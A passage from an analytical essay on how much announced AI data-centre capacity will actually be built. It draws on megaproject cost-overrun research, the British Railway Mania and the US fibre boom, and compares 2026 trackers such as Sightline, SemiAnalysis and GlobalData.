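A hyperscaler could cover a $3 billion shortfall from its profits, but a small developer might have to sell part of the project cheaply to a new investor or build less of it. If the developer can build in equal phases, the original $10 billion will pay for about 77% of the planned capacity. Otherwise, the lenders may be left with an unfinished building.

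Delay makes the gap bigger. At 8% interest, a year's delay on a fully drawn $7.5 billion loan adds $600 million in interest, with no rent coming in to pay it. Flyvbjerg calls the combination of rising construction costs, delays and accumulating interest a "debt trap". Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France, fell into one. It had told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget and financing costs 140% over, while revenue was half the forecast. The tunnel opened and works well, but the company became insolvent and many investors lost their money.

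Data-centre developers have some protection against cost overruns. Lenders usually demand a guaranteed maximum price, which passes part of an overrun to the builder if the builder can afford it. Chips also account for $30 billion of Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per GW, and the buyer can fix their price in a purchase contract. A 30% overrun on the remaining $14 billion would add $4.2 billion, or less than 10% of the cost of the whole campus. But for a developer who is paying only for the $14 billion part, the overrun would still be 30%.

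### Why sponsors announce large numbers

In his 2002 study, Flyvbjerg favored "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying" as the explanation for underestimated costs over optimism, the kinder explanation. He tells KHL's *Megaprojects* that projects compete for limited money in "a beauty contest" that rewards whoever understates costs and overstates benefits.

Selection can also cause overruns, even when planners are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Suppose a hundred planners make honest estimates, some too high and some too low, and investors fund the ten projects that look cheapest. Many of those ten will have planners who happened to estimate too low, so the funded projects will overrun on average. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this kind of selection may affect their data.

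The need to secure power gives data-centre developers another reason to exaggerate. Grid operators often allocate capacity in order of application, and a developer who asks for too little may lose the chance to expand. Asking for too much often costs only a fee, so developers request more than they need or submit the same project in several places. In Australia, Oxford Economics compared 44 GW of connection requests with average data-centre use of 0.45 GW. Projects that were unlikely to proceed accounted for almost 90% of the difference between the requests and the power that the data centres would eventually draw.

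A large announced total can also help companies win over officials. Ansar and colleagues think some companies inflate their plans to win government incentives, and a mayor may be more willing to approve a noisy building if it comes with a multibillion-dollar investment. Flyvbjerg adds that politicians enjoy the publicity of launching huge projects, so they have little reason to question the figure.

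Announcements are also aimed at investors. GlobalData analysts write in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) that technology companies pitched unprecedented projects in 2025 partly to raise capital. A big plan can support a listed company's share price by suggesting future growth long before the costs appear in its accounts. A private developer needs a tenant to get a loan, and may need to look large to attract one. In both cases the announcement is part of the effort to raise money, so it isn't evidence that the money has been raised.

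Companies may also announce large projects to deter competitors. If a rival believes that 5 GW of new data centres will soon open nearby, it may expect lower rents and build less. Ansar and colleagues call this "game-theory capex" (capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lasting assets). They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and the tactic should become less effective as rivals see more announced projects go unbuilt.

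These motives matter more because a developer can usually withdraw at little expense before signing for power or equipment. Robb (2026) reports in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* that developers cancelled 6 GW of large projects in Georgia in the three months to September 2025. Other developers stop work without announcing a cancellation, which can leave a project in the totals for years. The discount should therefore be heaviest when a project has only a press release behind it, and much lighter once the sponsor has signed contracts that would be costly to break.

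### Objections to the comparison

In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman offered a more optimistic account of overruns, arguing that planners underestimate both the difficulties they will face and their own ability to solve them. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the true cost, so people start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and the results also turn out better than expected. The road bridge across Denmark's Great Belt fits his theory well, since it cost 45% more than planned but its benefits were 90% above the forecast.

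Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to emphasising unexpected successes. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, higher benefits failed to make up for higher costs in 80% of cases. This reply is strong for roads and railways, where capacity limits how far benefits can exceed the forecast. It is weaker for AI, where Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in five months. But an unfinished campus earns nothing, so unexpected demand can close a funding gap only if investors see it early enough to put in more money.

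Other critics dispute how Flyvbjerg chose and interpreted his cases. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) observes that his explanation makes the specific features of each project largely irrelevant. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that his evidence didn't establish lying, and that costs often rise because the design changes as planners learn what they need. On the Michigan campus, for example, the cost per gigawatt may not have risen if Related Digital more than doubled the planned computing capacity.

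Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample also has limits. They used whatever projects had reliable records, and more than half of their cost figures come from roads. They believe that badly run projects are less likely to release data, so the true overruns are probably worse. This is plausible but hard to check. Grist reports that Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found overruns in more than 75% of a separate set of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. The general pattern looks solid, though Flyvbjerg's explanation of it remains disputed.

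The best objection comes from Flyvbjerg's own theory. In his database, only five types of project avoid fat tails: solar, wind, fossil-fuel power plants, electricity transmission and roads. He credits their modularity, meaning that they are assembled from many similar parts, so workers improve with repetition. Data centres are fairly modular too. Builders repeat the same hall, and factories supply the racks and much of the cooling equipment. A campus can also open one hall at a time, whereas a nuclear plant earns nothing until it is complete.

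A little direct evidence suggests that repetition helps. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* found that the most standardised data-centre projects took about 5.5 months from announcement to breaking ground, compared with 25 months for the least standardised. Commissioning took 1.1 months, compared with 5.4. More experienced companies probably standardise more, so their experience may explain part of the difference. General inflation in the sector is also modest. The consultancy Turner & Townsend put it at 5.5% for traditional data centres in 2025 and found that AI sites cost 7–10% more, according to Global Construction Review.

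The power supply is less standardised. Large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, and a campus may need its own substation or power plant. New generations of chips can also force a redesign of the cooling during construction. I still expect overruns on the buildings to be closer to those of wind farms or ordinary power plants than to nuclear reactors.

Modularity also doesn't help a project that never finds a tenant or a grid connection. US energy developers cancelled about 266 GW of announced projects in 2025, even though several of the project types with the best cost records are in energy. The case for a heavy discount therefore depends mostly on how many campuses fail before construction, which overrun data don't measure.

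Ansar and colleagues try to fill that gap with data-centre figures, but their comparisons are loose. Across four sets of regional figures, deliveries range from 38% to 70% of what they count as expected, which doesn't match their headline range of 35–50%. For North America, they divide the 1.7 GW added in 2024 by more than 3 GW of construction activity, although builders may not have planned to finish all of it that year. For Europe's main markets, they compare nine months of deliveries with a forecast for the full year. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the full-year share would have been 70% instead of 52%.

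Their advice is also milder than the word "bragawatts" suggests. They recommend planning for 40–60% of announced capacity to arrive two to three years late, and say the main constraint is physical construction rather than money. This supports a large discount on how much capacity will open by a particular date, but a smaller one on how much will eventually open.

The discount also depends on whose announcements the total includes. SemiAnalysis objects that lists of public announcements contain too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers, who seek publicity early. Applying the failure rate from such a list to Microsoft or Google would probably be too pessimistic.

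Even after a severe discount, the buildout could be historically large. Van Nieuwerburgh's range for planned US capacity tops out at 200 GW, and a 75% cut to that figure would still leave 50 GW, about as much as the country has installed today.

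## The view that the money arrives and much of it is then lost

People who hold the third view expect plenty of money at first and a shortfall later. In a technology boom, they argue, investors rush to fund builders, who complete much of what they start. Then revenue falls short of forecasts and lenders stop lending, which leaves later projects without funding. A forecaster who accepts this would discount announcements for 2027 slightly and those for 2030 much more.

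The economist Paul Krugman compares AI spending with the British Railway Mania of the 1840s and says warnings of a huge AI bubble are getting louder. The investment firm Alhambra Partners thinks AI is near the end of a "frenzy" phase that canals, railways and the internet also went through. The commentator Charles Hugh Smith is gloomier. In *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today*, he argues that AI has all the risks of earlier manias without their benefits to society.

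Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same historical comparison but doesn't predict a crash. He warns that financial stress often follows rapid, debt-funded expansion when demand disappoints. But he also writes that none of the risks he lists makes a bad outcome imminent, and that it would be premature to call AI infrastructure a danger to the whole financial system.

### The British Railway Mania

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) explains that to apply, promoters had to show that subscribers had paid a 10% deposit and had undertaken to provide 75% of the capital. An authorised railway therefore had a permit and something close to committed capital, which many announced data centres still lack.

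Many railways never got that far. *The Times* estimated that promoters launched 1,263 projects in 1845. Campbell and Turner count 562 applications to Parliament by the end of that year, while Odlyzko (*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, 2010) gives about 800. The table combines Odlyzko's figures for authorised miles with the operating figures from his later paper (*The Railway Mania*, 2012).

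| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | – | 5,996 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |
| 1851 | – | 6,890 | £2,220 |

Parliament authorised 9,768 miles of railway in the five years to 1848. The network grew by about 4,850 miles between 1843 and 1851, so companies had opened roughly half of the authorised mileage by then, though some of the new lines had been authorised earlier. Odlyzko puts the share opened by 1852 at about 60%, but his total of almost 12,000 authorised miles seems to include some 2,000 that were open before the boom. Companies abandoned or postponed many of the remaining lines.

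Investors initially promised most of the capital for these railways rather than paying it. They put down a deposit on each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company demanded through "calls" as construction went on. Someone with £100 could put £5 down on each of twenty £50 shares and owe another £900. Buyers who planned to resell at a profit might never expect to pay the rest.

At the end of 1845, at the height of the boom, the London Stock Exchange listed 186 new railways. Campbell (2010) calculates in *Bubbles and Leverage* that their shareholders had agreed to provide £158 million in total but had paid only £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the railways.

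The large calls came between 1846 and 1848. Campbell examined 971 calls from 1843 to 1850 and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7%, relative to other railway shares, in the week of a call. In 1848 the average fall was 16.1%. Investors were probably selling some shares to pay the instalments on others, and part of the fall reversed within five weeks. Campbell estimates that, four months after an instalment was due, the default rate was 19% when the instalment exceeded the value of the share and 8.5% when it didn't. A company could sue for the money, but legal costs made it tempting to seize and resell the shares instead.

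Construction kept growing long after the share boom ended. Share prices peaked in August 1845, but railway investment didn't peak until 1847, when it reached 6.7% of GDP. About 60% of the growth in the network between 1843 and 1851 came after 1847. Odlyzko's explanation is that companies had already spent so much that it was better to finish a line and earn a small return than to abandon it and get nothing. In October 1848, several leading railways announced that they wouldn't go ahead with much of their planned construction. By April 1850, Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares had fallen 66% from its peak.

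The East Anglian Railway is an extreme example of a line that opened and still ruined its investors. Its promoters planned 87 miles for £764,400. By the end of 1848 the company had stopped building, with 68 miles in service (78% of the plan) and £1,247,382 spent (163% of the planned cost). In 1855 its revenue was still only half the forecast.

Promoters across the industry told investors to expect average construction costs of about £20,000 per mile, annual revenue of £2,000 per mile, and running costs equal to 40% of revenue, implying an annual profit of £1,200 per mile, or 6% of the construction cost. According to Odlyzko, construction actually cost about 50% more, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue. If revenue was 35% lower, these moderate errors together cut the return by nearly two-thirds, to 2.2% (£650 on £30,000).

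### Could investors have known?

In July 1845 *The Times* asked where all the money for the planned railways would come from, and Odlyzko finds that this question dominated the debate. Few critics asked whether the finished lines would attract enough traffic. Investors found most of the money for the lines that opened, but they lost money because traffic was too small. A forecaster who asks only whether AI companies can raise money could also overlook the risk of too little demand.

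Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to see that the railways as a group couldn't earn the returns they expected. Campbell argues that share prices didn't look unreasonable at the 1845 peak. After allowing for unpaid calls, he estimates that a new railway needed to pay a dividend of at least about 5.3% to match other companies' shares, and established railways were then paying up to 7.2%. Most of the investors weren't novices. Campbell and Turner found that merchants subscribed 30.7% of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, subscribed 1.2%. Experience evidently didn't protect investors from a shared error about demand, which weakens the argument that today's large institutions would not all overlend at once.

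The railway boom of the 1830s makes a crash harder to predict. Investors backed about £50 million of railways, the lines cost about £75 million to complete, and early returns looked poor, so critics seemed to have been right. Within a few years, dividends rose and investors came to see the projects as a success, which encouraged them to back the much larger boom of the 1840s. Overruns and disappointing early profits occurred in both booms, so they don't show that AI investors will lose their money.

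### The American fibre boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local American phone markets to competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, trace the boom that began in 1997 to changes in regulation and technology that also made demand much harder to forecast. New companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable.

Annual US telecom investment peaked at about $120 billion in 2000, according to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the telecom boom with AI. Telecom companies issued about 15% of new American junk bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000. Noam (2006) reports that the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide.

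Equipment makers also lent money to their own customers. Lucent committed about $8.1 billion, and commitments across the industry reached perhaps $25–33 billion by late 2000. Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion exceeds that range, before adjusting for inflation. In both cases the supplier's sales depend partly on its own lending, so those sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay with their own money.

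Telecom companies justified their networks by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Odlyzko's measurements showed that it was doubling roughly every year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Demand was growing extremely fast by ordinary standards, but the builders had planned for far more.

Estimates of how much fibre was in use vary, but all are low. Washington Monthly cites a Merrill Lynch study that found only 2.6% of new fibre in use, after companies had spent $90 billion on it. The American Prospect, citing the *New York Times*, reports that companies worldwide spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre and equipped 5% of it to carry data. These shares exaggerate the waste, because most of the cost of a new route is digging the trench, and spare strands add little. A forecaster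 must still define "built" carefully, because counting fibre in the ground rather than fibre in use would have made the boom look like a success.

Global Crossing, which had built an international network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion of debt and $104 billion of reported assets. WorldCom had hidden more than $3.8 billion of operating costs by recording them as investment, so fraud as well as weak demand contributed to its collapse. Noam finds that network companies halved their capital investment in the slump. The industry did not stabilise until 2004.

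The networks kept running, and customers went on using cables that the original investors had paid for. AP reported that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told senators after WorldCom's bankruptcy filing that he didn't expect it to cause a crisis in services. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion. Singapore's ST Telemedia took control of Global Crossing in 2003. WorldCom left bankruptcy under the name MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006.

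### How AI compares in size

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the planned AI buildout with earlier American infrastructure booms. His railway figure covers a later and longer period than Britain's railway mania.

| Boom | Period | Average investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
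| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The first four figures measure actual spending, while the last depends on announcements. Van Nieuwerburgh takes 200 GW of announced and planned capacity, multiplies it by his cost of $41 billion per GW to get $8.2 trillion, and spreads that over eight years of a growing economy. If companies build half of that capacity, the figure falls to 1.4%, between electrification and the highways. If they build a quarter, it falls to 0.7%, slightly below telecoms. His comparison can't show that AI investment will be historically large, because he assumes that nearly all the announced projects go ahead.

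The AI boom looks smaller when measured by actual spending. Aldasoro and colleagues put US investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. They calculate that AI investment rose half as much, relative to GDP, as all IT investment did during the dot-com boom. AI can therefore look 3.5 times as large as the telecom boom or half as large as the dot-com boom, depending on whether one counts plans or spending and how broadly one defines the earlier boom.

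The size of a boom is also a poor guide to how much damage a bust would do. In the past investment booms that Aldasoro and colleagues examined, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when the boom ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy.

### What survives a bankruptcy

A bankrupt owner's assets keep working if the revenue covers the cost of running them. In an invented example, a 1 GW AI campus owes its lenders $6 billion a year and spends $2 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs. If its annual revenue falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, the owner can't pay everyone and defaults. A new owner without the old debt could still make $3 billion a year by keeping the computers on. The lenders would lose money, but the default wouldn't immediately reduce the world's computing capacity.

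For this reason, a forecaster shouldn't subtract a bankrupt company's operating data centres from the total. The larger loss would probably be in unstarted or unfinished campuses, because lenders who had just lost money would be reluctant to fund more.

But AI capacity is less durable than railway track or fibre. British companies could have stopped building railways in 1850 and still had a national network ten years later, as long as they maintained it. Chip designers bring out a new generation roughly every two years, and *The Capex Cycle* cites estimates that the rental price of an older leading chip has fallen around 70% since 2023. Large technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argues that two or three years would be more realistic, while others reply that older chips can still do less demanding work.

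Suppose chips last five years and a company has bought equal amounts in each of the past five. It must replace a fifth of them every year to keep its capacity steady. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion for the computing hardware in 1 GW, that costs $6 billion a year. If lenders and shareholders funded no purchases for three years, only 40% of the original chips would still be running. A long gap in funding could therefore shrink AI capacity, whereas the fibre bust left the cables in place.

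That calculation is probably too pessimistic. A chip whose rental price has fallen 70% can still do the same work, and its owner has a reason to keep it on while the rent exceeds the running costs. Chips lose value partly because better ones arrive, so if a slump cut purchases of new chips, the old ones would face less competition and might stay in use longer. But weak demand would also lower rents, which would tend to shorten their use.

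The buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, and another company could later fill an empty hall with better ones. An unfinished campus with a working substation could be valuable as unlit fibre was, which also needed new electronics before anyone could use it. But Van Nieuwerburgh warns that newer chips may need more power and cooling per rack than an older building can provide, and that refitting can be expensive.

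### Today's largest builders are profitable

The telecom companies borrowed heavily against weak or false earnings. By contrast, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly from the cash their businesses generated, according to *The Capex Cycle*. Although they are now borrowing more, most could survive a large loss on AI. This is a strong objection to predictions of a telecom-style wave of bankruptcies. AI companies' revenue is also growing quickly, whereas the telecom companies' sales never matched their forecasts.

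The British railways show the limits of that objection. The established companies were profitable before the mania, but they built branches and bought other lines, and Odlyzko finds that profits plummeted even at the well-run ones. Their size and income helped them survive. They could also cancel future work without going bankrupt, and several did so in October 1848. If AI revenue disappoints, a rich technology company will probably finish a campus that is nearly ready and drop the ones it has only announced. That would leave fewer abandoned buildings than a wave of bankruptcies would, but possibly just as many announced gigawatts unbuilt.

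Neoclouds are closer to the telecom builders because they borrow heavily. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had about $11 billion of debt in mid-2025, and about 71% of its second-quarter revenue came from Microsoft. By the third quarter, CoreWeave also had more than $55 billion of contracted sales, which few telecom builders could match. Those contracts make it much safer while its customers can pay, but they protect it less if demand falls across the industry and its customers are in trouble too.

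## How many announced data centres are real projects?

The three views differ first on which projects to count. A realisation rate can cover every announced campus, or only those with land, power and an experienced builder. Much of the public argument about data-centre delays in 2026 came from people comparing rates that covered different sets of projects.

### A forecast that sites would open late

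The most widely repeated figure comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy and infrastructure. Early in 2026 it was tracking 777 data centres worldwide that were larger than 50 MW and had been announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. Developers had promised to open about 140 of them that year, adding at least 16 GW. About 5 GW of this was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the capacity promised for 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

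The firm based this partly on what happened in 2025. Of the 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang. In its press release, Sightline applies the 26% to capacity instead of projects, but the two shares would match only if the late projects were, on average, as large as the rest. Another 10% of projects quietly moved their opening dates, so perhaps 36% missed the date their developers first gave. Wang expected 2026 to be worse, because developers had planned the 2025 sites before labour and equipment became so scarce.

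Even so, Sightline was forecasting rapid growth. If 50–70% of the planned 16 GW opened on time, the world would gain 8–11 GW in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a gain of nearly 6 GW in 2025, which was a record. Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects among its 777 sites, about 1%. That share will rise, since most of the sites weren't due yet.

Reaching even 8 GW by December would have required at least 3 GW from sites where Sightline saw no construction in February. Either the forecast was too optimistic, or Sightline had missed a good deal of construction.

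### How "late" became "cancelled"

Sightline was partly responsible for the confusion that followed. Its study, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), is subtitled "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize", which sounds like a forecast of cancellations. On the day the study came out, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's sites would be late "or may never be built at all".

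Bloomberg brought the data to a much larger audience on 1 April, in a report about the US. In Semafor's summary of it, *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026), nearly half of the year's planned projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". Sightline expected the US to account for about 12 GW of the worldwide total. Tom's Hardware presented the forecast as something that had already happened in its headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), but called it a projection in the article. TechSpot (2026) applied Sightline's worldwide 30–50% to the US and attributed the words "delayed or canceled" to the firm.

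By October, the claim was also no longer limited to one year. KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) asks in its full headline why "nearly half of all planned projects" are late or cancelled. That covers every planned data centre in the country, whereas the forecast eight months earlier was that up to half of one year's capacity would open late.

The repetition also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader could easily mistake one dataset for half a dozen that agree. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same figures (777 projects, 190 GW and 30–50%) as new findings from a firm called Currence.

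### SemiAnalysis's reply

SemiAnalysis published its rebuttal, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), on 18 June. The firm reported that its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over six months by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which developers build and lease out. It accused rival forecasters of using AI tools to collect press releases and then believing the claims in them.

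Data City in Texas is their clearest example. Energy Abundance announced it as a 5 GW campus, with the first 300 MW to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no further news of the project and no sign of construction in satellite images, and the company's website offered little beyond a contact button. APR Energy announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025 and hoped to open the first phase in early 2026, but it was still looking for a developer and a customer. A list based on the companies' announcements would count both projects as late data centres, even though neither was ever close to being built.

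A real project can also look like a failure if a tracker lists its full capacity under the year its first phase is due to open. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in 2026, but some public estimates listed the whole 1.2 GW for that year. By those estimates, Cloudburst would appear to have missed 96% of its target even if it opened the 50 MW on time. SemiAnalysis expected the first 50 MW to be late, but Cloudburst had broken ground and won local approval.

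The article's other examples show that projects with customers also run late. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the neocloud Nebius 25 MW in New Jersey by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The first 25 MW arrived around October, and the site still had only about 25 MW running in mid-December. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW building was ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months of work instead of the planned four. Late suppliers accounted for two of the extra months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much of the rest. The article still calls this very fast by industry standards, so the delay was due more to an unrealistic schedule than to slow construction.

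Core Scientific missed its target for delivering a data centre in Denton, Texas, to CoreWeave. Late in 2024 it expected to start delivering capacity by the middle of 2025. It then disclosed permitting problems and promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. Satellite images from 29 October 2025 showed several buildings without the chillers that cool the computers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that Core Scientific would not meet the deadline. Denton had a signed tenant throughout. Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, also has a signed tenant, and SemiAnalysis now expects its first power in 2029.

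### Which firm is right?

Two trackers can report very different shortfalls and both be right, because they may count different announcements. Suppose developers have promised 10 GW for a single year. Experienced companies are building 6 GW of it and open 5.4 GW on time, while newcomers have announced the other 4 GW and open 0.4 GW. A tracker that lists all 10 GW will show a 42% shortfall, while one that excludes the newcomers' projects will show 10%, even if their records of what opened are identical.

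SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast hardly moved because it had already shifted speculative projects to 2028 or later. That is a sensible way to forecast 2026, but it doesn't tell us whether those projects will exist in 2028. A stable forecast can also be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues count their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026 as a success, but they were writing in June, and the figure matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

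SemiAnalysis's criticism of Sightline's 5 GW figure is also weaker than it seems, because the two companies may be counting different things. SemiAnalysis says the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites, but it doesn't limit that total to capacity due in 2026, as Sightline does. Sightline probably did miss some construction, which would explain the puzzle in its forecast, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

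Both firms have a commercial interest in the answer, because they sell competing data to utilities, investors and technology companies, and each gains if customers come to distrust free lists of announcements. The SemiAnalysis article's discussion of another late project is behind a paywall. Sightline tells potential clients that they must learn to separate speculative projects from those that can be built, which is close to what SemiAnalysis accuses it of failing to do.

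Their accounts of who is late are also similar. Wang told Latitude Media that delays seemed worst among smaller and newer companies. But established developers can be late too. QTS, which unusually publishes the status of its sites, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was still under construction in early 2026, although QTS had committed to open it by the end of 2025.

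SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following: secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. This test is useful and much stricter than relying on a press release, but it doesn't cover financing.

### Places in the Texas queue

Grid connection requests are the broadest measure of proposed data centres. By April 2026, ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large electricity users, over 87% of it for data centres. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the requests phantom demand. The remaining 100 GW or so would still exceed the grid's record demand of about 85 GW.

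Texas passed Senate Bill 6 to discourage speculative requests. Applicants must now prove they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept terms under which the grid can cut their supply. SemiAnalysis reports that speculative filings then began to slow.

The queue still grew to roughly 474 GW in late August, about 16% more than in April, according to *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026). The $100,000 fee is too small to explain much of any slowdown, since it adds only about $2 per $1 million of spending on a 1 GW campus costing $44 billion. Requiring proof of site control probably has more effect, because developers can no longer apply with land they only hope to buy. A fee charged per megawatt requested would be a better test of how many applicants are serious.

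A forecaster can therefore learn something from how a queue responds to a new rule, but very little from its size. SemiAnalysis estimates that requests from large users across the US grew from over 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by June. Developers can't plausibly have found tenants and lenders for another 500 GW in six months.

### The other counts

At least five more groups published counts of troubled projects in 2026. The analytics firm SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checks its findings against permits and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) summarises SynMax's results as reported by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy responded that their sites were on schedule.

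Other trackers record setbacks rather than construction. Data Center Watch records projects that local opponents have blocked or slowed. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) attributes it to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report the tracker's quarterly results for 2026. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that the firm Relae counts only outright cancellations. The last entry in the table comes from RegLayer, a regulatory data firm. The *Financial Times* published RegLayer's count in October, and a Korean journalist, 정 (2026), summarised it in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

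| Count | Period or date | Population | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline (Wang) | February 2026 | About 140 large sites worldwide due in 2026 | Capacity unlikely to open by year-end | 30–50% |
| SynMax (Tom's Hardware) | April 2026 | US sites due in 2026 | Sites likely to be over three months late | About 40% |
| GlobalData (MEED) | June 2026 | 583 projects announced in 2025 | Projects still in the pre-execution stage | 90% |
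| Data Center Watch (Rogelberg) | January–March 2026 | US projects facing opposition | Late or cancelled | At least 75 projects, over $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch (TechSpot) | April–June 2026 | US projects facing opposition | Late or blocked | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae (McLaren) | July–September 2026 | US projects facing opposition | Cancelled | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| RegLayer (정) | 2026 to October | Large US projects | Late, withdrawn or refused approval | At least 47 projects |

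SynMax's 40% is the best independent support for Sightline's 30–50% range, since it falls in the middle and comes from a different method. GlobalData's 90% is much less alarming than it looks, because an AI data centre takes at least two or three years to permit, power and build. Most projects announced in 2025 would not have begun construction by June 2026 even if everything had gone well.

GlobalData's ratings are a better guide to how many projects will go ahead, but they leave a very wide range. Of the 526 projects still in the pre-execution stage, it rated 31 as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as medium and 108 as low. If only those 31 go ahead, along with the 57 already past that stage, the share is 15% of the original 583. If every medium project also goes ahead, it is 81%. GlobalData also found 149 projects from 2023 that had not begun construction. The 2023 projects would be a fairer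 test of whether projects get built, but MEED gives only the dollar value of that year's announcements, not their number, so a rate can't be calculated.

Estimates of the value of US data centre projects blocked or delayed by local opposition vary widely. Data Center Watch valued them at $156 billion for all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), and its figures for two quarters of 2026 add up to $198 billion. STL Partners, another research firm, estimated the US total at about $77 billion, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). The two firms may cover different periods or use different criteria for when a protest has delayed a project. Data Center Watch's 2026 figures may also count some projects twice, because a project that remains delayed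 from March to April could appear in both quarters.

A total that combines cancelled and delayed projects doesn't show how many were cancelled. An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two. Over two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion, so blocked projects made up only 28% of the total. RegLayer's count of 47 projects also combines cancellations and delays. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, wrote that all 47 had "fallen through", although some were only delayed. The same mistake was made with Sightline's forecast in the spring.

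None of these counts estimates what share of all announced capacity will eventually open. A few analysts have tried:

- Wood Mackenzie found that 33% of 241 GW of disclosed US capacity was under active development, in a figure quoted by CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).
- Bernstein's analysts think about 35% of planned sites are feasible, according to Christian.
- TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) expects the world to add just over 100 GW in five years, compared with more than 200 GW announced.

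A third to a half is therefore a reasonable starting point for the share of real projects in a long, unfiltered list of announcements, but it is only a range of expert opinion. Wood Mackenzie measured which projects are active now, and some of those will be abandoned while others have yet to start. The other two estimates are forecasts that no one can check for years.

### How the forecasts looked by late 2026

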